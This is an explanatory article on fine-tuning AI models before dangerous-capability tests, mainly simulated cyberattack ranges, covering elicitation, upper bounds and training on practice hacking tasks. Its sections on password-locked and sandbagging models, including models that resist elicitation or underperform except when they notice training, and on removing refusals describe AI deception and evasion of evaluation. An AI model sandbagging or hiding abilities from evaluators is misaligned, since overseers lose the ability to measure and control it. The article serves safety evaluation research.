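# Fine-tuning AI models on related tasks before testing them for dangerous agentic abilities

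## What capability elicitation is and where fine-tuning fits

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes run these tests around the time of a model's release, and the results help determine what safeguards the model needs. Capability elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can on such a test. An evaluator can write better prompts, build a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act), or train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Few researchers object to elicitation itself, but they disagree about how much fine-tuning a test requires and what material to train on.

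The disagreement arises because it is often unclear why a model failed a test. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran several of them against a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model tested, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download and therefore retrain. It kept pace with a leading closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to step 11, and then stalled. AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the record of such a run does not settle the cause. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. It may also have had both but needed better preparation,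 since AISI did no elicitation specific to these models and thinks its results probably understate the models' abilities slightly.

Under-elicitation occurs when a test produces a lower result than the model could reach with the effort a real user or attacker would spend. It casts doubt on failures far more than on successes. A model that takes over a simulated network can take over similar networks, whatever setup the evaluator used, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been under-elicited. Developers rely on these failures when they argue that a model is safe to release.

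### Long runs and short tasks

Evaluators can test an ability such as hacking in parts or as a whole. A component task is a short test of one step of a harmful operation. In security, it is often a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the solver must break into a prepared system and find a hidden string. In an end-to-end run, the model must complete the whole operation or a safe imitation of it. METR (formerly ARC Evals), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses "end-to-end" to describe harmful work that a system completes without humans being the bottleneck. A human may still start the work, for instance by stealing a model and fine-tuning it for the purpose.

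Component tasks are quick to run and their failures are fairly easy to interpret, but they don't test whether a model can connect one step to the next. The AI security company Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they must chain those tasks together or fix their own errors. End-to-end runs test this, but their steps depend on one another, so a run that stops at step 11 of 32 provides no evidence about the remaining steps.

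AISI encountered this problem in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model failed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which AISI had built around industrial control equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The following month, AISI reported that a later version of the model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

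The length of a task strongly affects a model's score. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ends the run. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p* to the power *t*. A 32-step attack succeeds about 19% of the time if *p* is 95%, and about 72% of the time if *p* is 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that success falls to a rate *s* at a task length of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). A 50% success rate corresponds to about 14 steps when *p* is 95% and 69 steps when *p* is 99%. A modest amount of practice that made each step slightly more reliable could therefore turn a model that usually fails the attack into one that usually completes it.

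Real runs do not follow the formula closely. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a deliberately simple task, which was to look up numbers in a supplied table and keep a running total. They gave the models all the knowledge and the whole plan, and most models made almost no errors on the first turn. Yet even the best model in the main experiment, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further, except in models that reason at length before answering. The researchers conclude that a breakdown on a long task should not be taken for an inability to reason, which is close to the evaluator's worry about a stalled attack.

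In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic tasks from software engineering, computer use and science. They analyzed 2,518 trajectories (full records of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the results it saw). After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if it followed a wrong step than if it followed a correct one. Some of this may be because mistakes cluster in hard parts of a task, so the ratio may overstate how much one error causes the next. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from an earlier error in reasoning or planning, so an evaluator who looks only at where a run visibly failed may well blame the wrong skill.

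The strongest models have now passed the hardest of these tests. Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. More elicitation would not change the result on this range for the two Astra models. But GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and any model that fails the next, harder test might still pass with more elicitation.

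### What fine-tuning changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. A prompt or scaffold changes only the model's input and what software does with its output, not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes it as training the model further on a smaller, tailored dataset. The effect stays in the model, so an evaluator doesn't have to repeat in every prompt what the model has already learned from fine-tuning.

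There are two main methods of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects recorded examples of good performance and trains the model to produce similar output. For the network attack, these might be trajectories of successful break-ins on practice networks, made by human experts or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the task many times without recordings to copy, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A practice network suits RL because software can check whether the model obtained a password or reached a given machine.

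Supervised fine-tuning and RL fail in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning depends on demonstrations, which are expensive and may not suit the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an example from a set of machine-learning research tasks, where AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the humans might lose a useful habit. RL can produce such habits without demonstrations, but it can only reinforce a success after the model happens to reach one. If the model never gets past step 11 and earns no credit for partial progress beyond it, RL has no success to reinforce past that step.

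### Five levels of preparation

An evaluator about to run The Last Ones can prepare the model to different levels. The levels differ in what has been done to the model itself. Prompts, scaffolds and the compute allowed per run can vary within each level.

1. The model as released. The evaluator connects it to a standard scaffold and tells it to take over the network. AISI's test of the open-weight models was close to this. A low score may reflect weak hacking, but it may also reflect a refusal: DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, occasionally declined some of AISI's short security tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again.

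2. Refusals removed. The evaluator uses a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse requests, or has the developer switch off its safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests run with cyber safeguards disabled. The model now attempts the attack, but it has had no extra practice at anything.

3. General training in tool use and agency. Here the model learns to follow instructions exactly, work at a command line, keep track of a long job and carry on after a setback. The practice material might be repairing software or searching for documents, with no break-ins in it. ARC Evals, in guidelines it wrote for evaluators, treats basic training of this sort as a minimum. Many current models arrive with a good deal of it, because their developers sell them as agents.

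4. Training on related tasks, or task-specific fine-tuning. The evaluator builds other practice networks, with different layouts and different weaknesses, and trains the model to break into them by supervised fine-tuning, RL or both. The Last Ones stays out of the training data, which makes it a held-out task. The model comes to it having practised how to map a network, move from one machine to another and recover when an attack fails, but without having seen this network.

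5. Training on the test tasks themselves. The model trains on The Last Ones, or on a written solution to it. A perfect score might then show only that it has memorised the route. ARC Evals rules this out.

These kinds of training overlap. Training on related tasks is close to training on the test if the practice networks are near-copies of The Last Ones. A developer whose general agent training includes hundreds of security exercises has already done some task-specific fine-tuning before the evaluator begins.

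### Where the dispute lies

The dispute over fine-tuning before a test is about training on related tasks. A determined attacker might train a model this way, so a test without such training could miss abilities the attacker would reach. But the training may also teach the model a skill it did not have, and the test would then measure the evaluator's training as much as the model. Few people object to removing refusals, since anyone who holds the weights can often undo refusal training easily, and nobody defends training on the test itself.

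General agent training is easy to mistake for task-specific fine-tuning, partly because evaluators who did either could say they "fine-tuned the model before testing." The same phrase also covers removing refusals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of company reports, lists "custom post-training" among OpenAI's methods for GPT-5 and gives a helpful-only version as the example. General and task-specific training can also both raise the score on the same long test. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the trained model would be equally suited to a test in an unrelated field. A model with general agent training could go straight on to a test of automated biology research, for example, whereas training on the practice networks prepares a model for break-ins.

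The confusion affects what a failure means. If a model with general agent training stalls at step 11, clumsiness with the command line is probably not the cause, but the evaluator still does not know whether practice on similar networks would have carried the model to step 12. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) observes that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, and treats fine-tuning on the task as a more robust method.

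Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that all leading AI companies should train and test task-specific versions of their models, because they underestimate the risk if they don't.

Another view is that whether to fine-tune before testing depends on the threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, with what skill, money and access, and by what steps. On this view, evaluators should fine-tune the model if attackers could retrain it themselves, because its weights are public or might be stolen, and can otherwise skip this step. ARC Evals supplies much of the reasoning for this view, but adds that an outside evaluator may suspect a developer of adjusting a model to fail particular tests, and that active elicitation guards against this even when the weights are secure.

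The remaining position is that a helpful-only model with good prompts and a good scaffold is enough. Redwood Research accepts this if the developer can show that the model is not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on the test). The author thought that models at the time could not sandbag in a targeted way, but developers would have to defend that judgement again for each more capable model.

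## Whether fine-tuning can set an upper bound

When a model fails a test even after fine-tuning, its developer would like to conclude that no attacker will get it to do better. Evaluators call such a result an upper bound, meaning a level that the model's performance in real misuse should not exceed. This conclusion is more plausible after fine-tuning than after prompting alone, because the evaluator has already tried one of the strongest methods an attacker could use, but it still depends on four premises.

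1. The evaluators match or exceed the attacker in skill, data and compute.
2. Attackers' methods will not improve much while the model is in use.
3. Training brings out whatever ability the model has.
4. The test tasks stand in for the real harm, so a model that fails them would fail at the harm as well.

An evaluator might train GLM-5.2 on practice networks and find that it still stalls at step 11 of The Last Ones. A criminal group might then train it past that step using better recordings of successful attacks, or do so a year later using a new method. The evaluator's training might also have been too short or too narrow to bring out a skill the model already had. And the group does not need to beat a network like The Last Ones if it can find a company with weaker defences.

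### Evaluators as stand-ins for attackers

Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. One is to bound what people could do with a model by prompting it, building software around it or retraining it. The other is to bound what the model might do unprompted if something in deployment triggered dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the test. In both cases, the evaluator replaces the unknown threat with a "bounding adversary", Clymer's term for a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. The stand-in for people who might misuse the model is a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, and the stand-in for the model itself is a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could.

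A red team fine-tunes a model because an attacker might do the same, while an evaluator worried about the model's own conduct does so to undo any sandbagging. The evaluator has reason to fine-tune even if no outsider could ever retrain the model.

Whether a red team can bound human misuse depends mostly on how its labour and skill compare with the attackers'. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model. Terrorists can also draw on the work of the world's machine learning researchers, and no developer can hire a team to match them. Clymer answers that these researchers publish their methods, so the red team reads the same papers as the terrorists and stays ahead of them. This argument works for attackers who depend on public research, but less well for a state intelligence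 service, which may develop good methods and keep them private.

Evaluators usually have only days or weeks to test a model before release, while its users may spend millions of hours with it afterwards. Developers can partly make up for this by giving evaluators advantages that users lack, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune. These advantages disappear if an attacker can download the weights.

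Evaluators can miss an ability that fine-tuning would reveal if they run out of time to set up the training. This happened in an experiment led by researchers at AISI, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests, and a blue team, playing the evaluators, had to find out which two. One of the two, called Oak, underperformed only on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The blue team had 80 person-hours for the phase in which it could train the models, and it ran out of time before it could set up training on tasks that involve tools, as these challenges do. It therefore classified Oak as harmless. After the game, the researchers found that fine-tuning on a single worked example would have raised Oak's score on the challenges by about 35 percentage points.

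Compute is less likely to be the evaluator's weak point. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of ways to improve finished models, Davidson, Denain and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that could afford to build the model can afford to fine-tune it, and so can many attackers if they have the weights. The two sides then differ mainly in skill, time and training data. Data may matter most for a long cyberattack, because a group that has broken into real companies may hold records of successful attacks that no evaluator could lawfully collect.

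### Methods that improve after the test

Even an evaluator who is more capable than every current attacker can test a model only with current methods. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for deciding when a model needs special safeguards, OpenAI designs evaluations to approximate everything that the adversary in a threat model could extract, and it includes fine-tuning if it will release the weights. But because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

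The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that evaluations give a lower bound, but that their purpose is to give an upper one. The objection is fair, because a lower bound cannot show that a model is safe to release. But a test can overestimate what attackers could do on the day it is run and still underestimate what they could do two years later. How long the test remains useful depends on how fast a finished model can improve.

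The earliest estimates come from Davidson and colleagues, who in 2023 surveyed published "post-training enhancements", which include tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and ways of generating more training data. These help on different tasks, so the researchers converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the original training compute to get the same improvement. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and reaching 55% without it would take five times the training compute, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

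These figures are hard to turn into a forecast for a particular danger. The survey involved no new experiments, and an enhancement worth a factor of 20 on one benchmark may help little on a simulated cyberattack. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a 2024 attempt to project the gains forward, includes a warning that it contains a lot of guesswork.

METR (2024) measured more directly how much it could improve the performance of a single family of models. It assembled 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard science questions, and gave them to successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. OpenAI's own post-training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% to about 30%. METR then revised the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions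 at each step. Together these changes raised the success rate by another 8 points, a difference small enough to have arisen by chance.

METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to make much more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. But it still expected substantial room for improvement, for reasons that matter when the attacker can fine-tune. METR could train the GPT-4 models only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. It did not train the acting model on human demonstrations. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have done less training and left easier gains for others to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much a modest effort with prompts and tools adds than of how much training on related tasks would add.

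Newer evidence suggests that the 8-point figure is a poor guide to the present. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up, apparently with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI attributes its faster releases to advances in reasoning that can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. An attacker holding an older model's weights might later apply some of the same methods to it. However, Epoch AI compared successive models and did not track a single model as methods improved. It also cautions that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks where correctness is hard to check. Its results are a reason to expect larger gains than METR found, but they do not show how large those gains would be for any particular model.

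Evaluators have two remedies. One is a safety margin, which METR included in its example evaluation protocol. The developer acts before the model reaches the dangerous level, to allow for later improvements. If a 50% success rate on some test would be dangerous, the developer might add safeguards at 30%. The size of the margin is hard to choose, particularly for long tasks. In the 32-step calculation given earlier, a small gain in the reliability of each step raised the success rate by more than 50 points, which a 20-point margin on the final score would not cover. If the evaluator can measure the reliability of each step, it would be safer to set the margin there and then calculate the improved model's success rate on the whole attack.

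The other remedy is to test again as methods improve. Clymer suggests treating a changing situation as a series of short periods, with a new evaluation for each, so that each result has to hold only until the next evaluation. OpenAI says it monitors changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Retesting protects the public only if the developer can still act on the results by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, which it cannot do for copies of the weights that other people already have.

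### Whether training brings out what a model can do

The model may still have an ability that the evaluator's training fails to bring out. This is hard to study because researchers who see a trained model fail normally can't tell whether it could have succeeded. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* solved this by building models with abilities that the researchers had hidden themselves.

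The researchers trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. On programming problems, for instance, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code like one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password. They could also test the model with the password, so they knew how well it would perform if they fully recovered the ability. They did this for programming, mathematics, finding errors in code, and multiple-choice exam questions, as well as a small artificial task.

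When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that this is because a full written solution gives the model more to learn from than a single letter does, and is harder to memorise. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt instead did not raise performance.

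Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced much weaker results. The locked model came to outperform Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, however many demonstrations it was trained on. According to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, this result matters for real evaluations. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and such a test may miss whatever the newer model can do better than the older one. Evaluators testing whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack have the same problem if the only available recordings come from a model that cannot complete the attack.

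Good demonstrations can still fail to bring out a particular model's full ability. On the task of finding errors in code, a password-locked model trained on high-quality reference answers still performed far below its level when unlocked with the password. When the researchers trained it on answers in the style it used when unlocked, the gap almost closed. The locked model apparently had the skill but could not imitate the reference answers well. An evaluator would not normally have answers in the unlocked model's style, and so would have recorded the lower score.

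The researchers also tried reinforcement learning (RL), and its success depended on how good the locked model's initial answers were. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on 64 of the best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding errors if the initial answers were good enough. RL did worse in mathematics. There, the locked model had learned to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the task, so it found few correct solutions to reinforce. When the locked model began by producing random text, RL recovered nothing.

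The researchers trained the models on demonstrations from only one part of the locked material, such as algebra, and tested them on the rest. Performance usually recovered as fully as it did with demonstrations from every part, although transfer varied on the multiple-choice questions. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked were not very effective. Training on related tasks therefore seems to bring out a hidden ability when the model also underperforms on those tasks, and may do little when it doesn't.

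Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern. Their other sandbagging model, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test, and training it on a demonstration from one generally raised its scores on the others. Oak, which underperformed only on the security challenges, did not improve on them after training on general reasoning problems or programming. The blue team also trained the models not to refuse requests, but this did not recover either model's hidden performance. Training on one demonstration from the affected test recovered the hidden performance of both.

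This does not fully show how well training on related tasks would work for an end-to-end cyberattack, because Taylor and colleagues did not train Oak on other security exercises, the closest equivalent of practice networks. If a model underperforms on hacking in general, training on practice networks should bring out the ability, because the model would underperform on them too and the training would correct it. If the model could recognise the final test and underperformed only there, training on other networks might not correct this. The evaluator would then need at least one demonstration from the test itself, and would have to measure performance on the parts that the demonstration did not cover.

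A later study by other researchers, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on models with hidden abilities. Activation steering changes the numbers inside a model as it runs but leaves its weights alone. To make the hidden abilities harder to bring out, some of the models had a second lock called circuit-breaking, which diverts a model's internal activity away from the hidden ability. According to a follow-up by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, the original study found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, that only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and that steering failed.

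Le and colleagues revised the finding about steering. They recorded a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to its value during honest answers. On 11 password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, which matched fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third, and it did not work on circuit-broken models. An evaluator can use the method only after finding a situation in which the model answers honestly. The method can then provide a check on fine-tuning, since a large gain from steering after a poor fine-tuning result would show that fine-tuning had not brought out the model's full ability.

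A second follow-up gives more reason for such a check. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game* on correct demonstrations, five times each. Updating all the weights gave average scores of 28% and 18%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. On one of the circuit-broken models, fine-tuning did better, scoring 58% compared with 27% for the five examples.

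These results look inconsistent with the finding that one demonstration is often enough. The most likely explanation is the type of task, since the models in this study answered multiple-choice questions, the one case where the earlier experiments needed hundreds of demonstrations. The two studies also used different models and training settings, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Evaluators should try several methods and report the highest score, because fine-tuning does not always beat a good prompt. The results also varied greatly between training runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted another model, Qwen3-32B, to sandbag and then fine-tuned it, its average score on a set of science questions was 77%, with a spread of plus or minus 32 points across the five runs, so an evaluator who trained it only once could have reported a score far from the average.

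All these models underperform because researchers trained or instructed them to, and a model that sandbagged of its own accord might behave differently. Clymer suggests that it would still respond to training, because a rule such as "do not underperform" is simple enough that a model should learn it from a few examples, much as models quickly learn to stop refusing. Taylor and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that reasons about when to hide an ability. Such a model might perform well whenever it noticed that it was in training and continue to sandbag elsewhere. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can be made to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, though supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

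Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a developer with reason to suspect sandbagging can either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or take a conservative upper estimate from results on which the model did not sandbag. The second option could be useful for long attacks. If a model does well at repairing large software systems and on every security task except the one that determines its release, the developer could assume that the model's hacking is as good as the rest of its work until there is evidence otherwise.

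The experimental evidence for fine-tuning is strongest on short tasks with clear answers and good demonstrations. No experiment tested whether fine-tuning could recover a hidden ability to carry out a 32-step operation. The experiments also covered only abilities that the right prompt could bring out. An attacker may train a model for longer and give it new abilities, so success at unlocking a password-locked model doesn't set an upper bound on what the attacker's model could do.

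### From failed runs to real attacks

Even if the evaluator has trained the model well and the model fails every run of the final test, the number of runs limits what the evaluator can conclude, as does any difference between the test and a real attack.

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a complete failure, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. The result is the 95% upper limit:

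*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 20 runs fail, 0.05 to the power 1/20 is about 0.861, so the upper limit is 1 − 0.861, or about 14%. The limit falls slowly as the evaluator adds runs.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 14% limit applies to a single attempt, and attackers can try more than once. At a 14% success rate, five independent attempts give about a 53% chance of at least one success, and 20 attempts give a 95% chance. The 95% figure follows from how the limit is defined. After any number of failed runs, the evaluator cannot rule out, at this confidence level, a model that would succeed at least once in 95% of series of that length. To bound what an attacker could achieve in hundreds of attempts, an evaluator needs either many more runs or another kind of evidence.

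The records of the runs can supply some of the missing information. A model whose twenty runs all stall by step 11 of 32 gets the same upper limit from the formula as a model whose twenty runs all reach step 31, but the second is plainly closer to success. An evaluator can also restart the model from later points in the attack to see whether it can manage the remaining steps. This tests steps that the model never reached by itself, although it no longer tests the whole operation.

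The limit also applies only to the combination of weights, scaffold, prompt and per-run budget that the evaluator tested. This restriction matters more with fine-tuning, because 20 runs of one trained model provide only one sample of what the training procedure can produce. An attacker could train several versions and keep the best. Given how much the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B varied, an evaluator should do the same, even if repeating the training leaves fewer test runs for each version.

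An upper bound also depends on how closely the test resembles the real harm, which these calculations do not measure. The test should be no harder than the real thing. A model that cannot take over a poorly defended practice network is unlikely to take over a well-defended company, but a model that fails against an unusually strong defence might still succeed against an ordinary one. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep easy tests alongside the hardest ones, even after the leading models have solved the easy ones.

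Real attackers also have options that a fixed test does not allow. They can search thousands of companies for one with an old, unpatched vulnerability, or wait for an employee to make a mistake. If the model stalls at one step, a moderately skilled criminal may complete that step by hand and let the model continue. A failed end-to-end run therefore shows at most that the model could not do the whole job alone. If the threat model includes a skilled human partner, the evaluator has to test the two together or assume that the human can supply some of the missing steps.

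Other differences make the real task harder than the simulation. Defenders may notice a real attack and respond, and the attacker may not get a second chance at the same target. A model that succeeds in a simulation without these obstacles could therefore fail in a real attack. These differences strengthen an upper bound, but an evaluator who relies on them should check that they apply to the weakest targets as well as to typical ones.

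### What an upper bound can mean

Fine-tuning can support an estimate of the most that a particular attacker could get a model to do with a given budget at a given date, but it cannot establish the most that anyone will ever get the model to do. For example, an evaluator might report that a team of ten security specialists spent three months and $200,000 fine-tuning the model with the best methods public in December 2026. The team trained five versions on practice networks, and the best one failed all 59 runs of a new test. The evaluator could estimate that a less skilled group with no more money, data or time, using the methods of that date, would succeed in fewer than 5% of attempts on similar networks.

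Stating these conditions makes the estimate much easier to check and update than a bare statement that the model "lacks the capability." A critic can object that the relevant criminals have more than $200,000, or that the practice networks were too different from the test. If a better training method appears in March 2027, the developer knows that the estimate is out of date and which part of the work to repeat.

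Sometimes a developer cannot make even a conditional estimate low enough. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out, after internal tests and expert assessments, that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 framework, that level includes finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. The tests had not given OpenAI good enough grounds to say that Astra lacked this ability, and the company could reach its conclusion without showing that the model had it.

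## How a model is fine-tuned for long agentic tests

If the imagined team of ten specialists chose unsuitable practice networks or stopped training too early, its 59 failed runs would be poor evidence about what a weaker group could achieve. METR has published guidance on preparing a model for such tests, and several research groups have since trained models for hacking tasks and described their methods. The evaluator first chooses practice tasks and divides them into sets. It then collects recordings of successful attempts, or builds environments that score attempts automatically, and trains the model. After checking for cheating and memorisation, it runs the end-to-end test.

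### Choosing and dividing the practice tasks

An evaluator first identifies the skills the final test requires, then chooses practice tasks that require the same skills. These tasks should be interactive. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that on CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 security tasks, a model's knowledge of security did not translate into an ability to attack or defend.

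In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a much shorter operation, privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a Linux computer tries to gain full control of it. They tested the model on an existing set of 12 scenarios. For training, they wrote ten programs that each plant one type of weakness in a fresh machine, with random user names, passwords and file locations. The model could therefore train on as many machines as needed without seeing any of the 12 test scenarios.

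Evaluators can also reuse old exercises. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 658 capture-the-flag challenges from a university teaching archive, after removing three that also appeared in its final tests. Setting up one challenge can take an expert an hour, so a language model wrote the set-up files.

METR's evaluation protocol separates training, development and test tasks. The model learns from the training tasks. The evaluator uses the development tasks to decide when to stop training and which prompt or scaffold to keep. Because the evaluator keeps whatever scores best on the development tasks, those scores gradually come to overstate the model's ability. The final result has to come from held-out test tasks that were not used to make these choices.

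Normann and colleagues kept the training, development and test sets separate, even at the level of individual file names. For one type of weakness, the training machines used 24 programs that an intruder can abuse and the development machines used three others. None of these programs appeared in the final test. The researchers also scanned every training trajectory for passwords, paths and other details from the test. They left escape from a Docker container (a sealed-off environment for running software) out of both the training and development sets, to see whether training on other types of weakness would help with it.

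The researchers then used the development machines to decide when to stop training. During RL, success on these machines peaked within the first 400 of 1,000 training steps and then fell, while success on the training machines stayed high. The model was overfitting, or adapting to the training machines at the expense of new ones. An evaluator who watched only the training scores would have kept training and tested a worse model.

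### Collecting successful trajectories

A stronger model can supply the recordings for supervised fine-tuning. Normann and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash attack the practice machines, then trained Qwen3 4B on recordings of 2,000 successful attempts. They also tried showing DeepSeek a solution and deleting it from the recordings afterwards. These recordings were shorter and cleaner, but Qwen3 4B succeeded in only 65.2% of development runs after training on them, compared with 73.2% after training on recordings that DeepSeek made without help. Removing the written reasoning from the unaided recordings lowered the success rate to 56.4%. The researchers think the unaided recordings worked better because they include exploration and recovery from mistakes, both of which a long attack is likely to need.

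Hints are still useful when the stronger model would otherwise fail. Zhuo and colleagues gave models published solutions to similar or identical challenges, with the flags removed, which raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217 out of 658. They deleted the hints before training. They also kept no more than two trajectories per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate, and ended up with 486 trajectories.

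The most capable models may have no stronger model to copy. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) instead had a model attempt 54 practice challenges once each, then fine-tuned it on its own 33 successes. This avoids the problem Anthropic had with Claude 3, whose training demonstrations came from a weaker model, but the model gets no direct training on the challenges it failed.

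Researchers usually keep a trajectory if it ends with the right flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* objects that nobody checks how the model got the flag before the trajectory becomes training data. The model might have guessed it or found a published solution online, and training on that trajectory would reinforce that behavior. A person or another model should therefore read at least a sample of the successful trajectories.

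### Reinforcement learning on rare successes

RL needs no recordings, but it does need the model to succeed sometimes. Suppose a model completes a whole operation once in 1,000 tries, and the evaluator trains it on batches of 64 attempts. The chance that a batch contains at least one success is:

1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%

About 15 in 16 batches therefore contain only failures. Common RL methods compare the attempts in a batch and adjust the model towards the better ones. If all 64 attempts get the same score, there is no better attempt to adjust towards, so the model learns nothing from the long runs the evaluator paid for.

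Shorter tasks solve much of this problem. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 tries, but completes a three-step section once in eight. A batch of 64 attempts at the section would contain about eight successes. The evaluator can train the model on such sections until it becomes more reliable, then lengthen them.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make successes frequent enough for RL to begin, and Normann and colleagues used it this way. Another option is to reward partial progress. *Mastermind* (2026) describes a system for reproducing known software vulnerabilities that gives graded scores for milestones. Normann and colleagues wanted to do the same but had no reliable way to measure progress across different types of weakness. Measuring progress should be easier on a practice network with numbered steps, such as The Last Ones.

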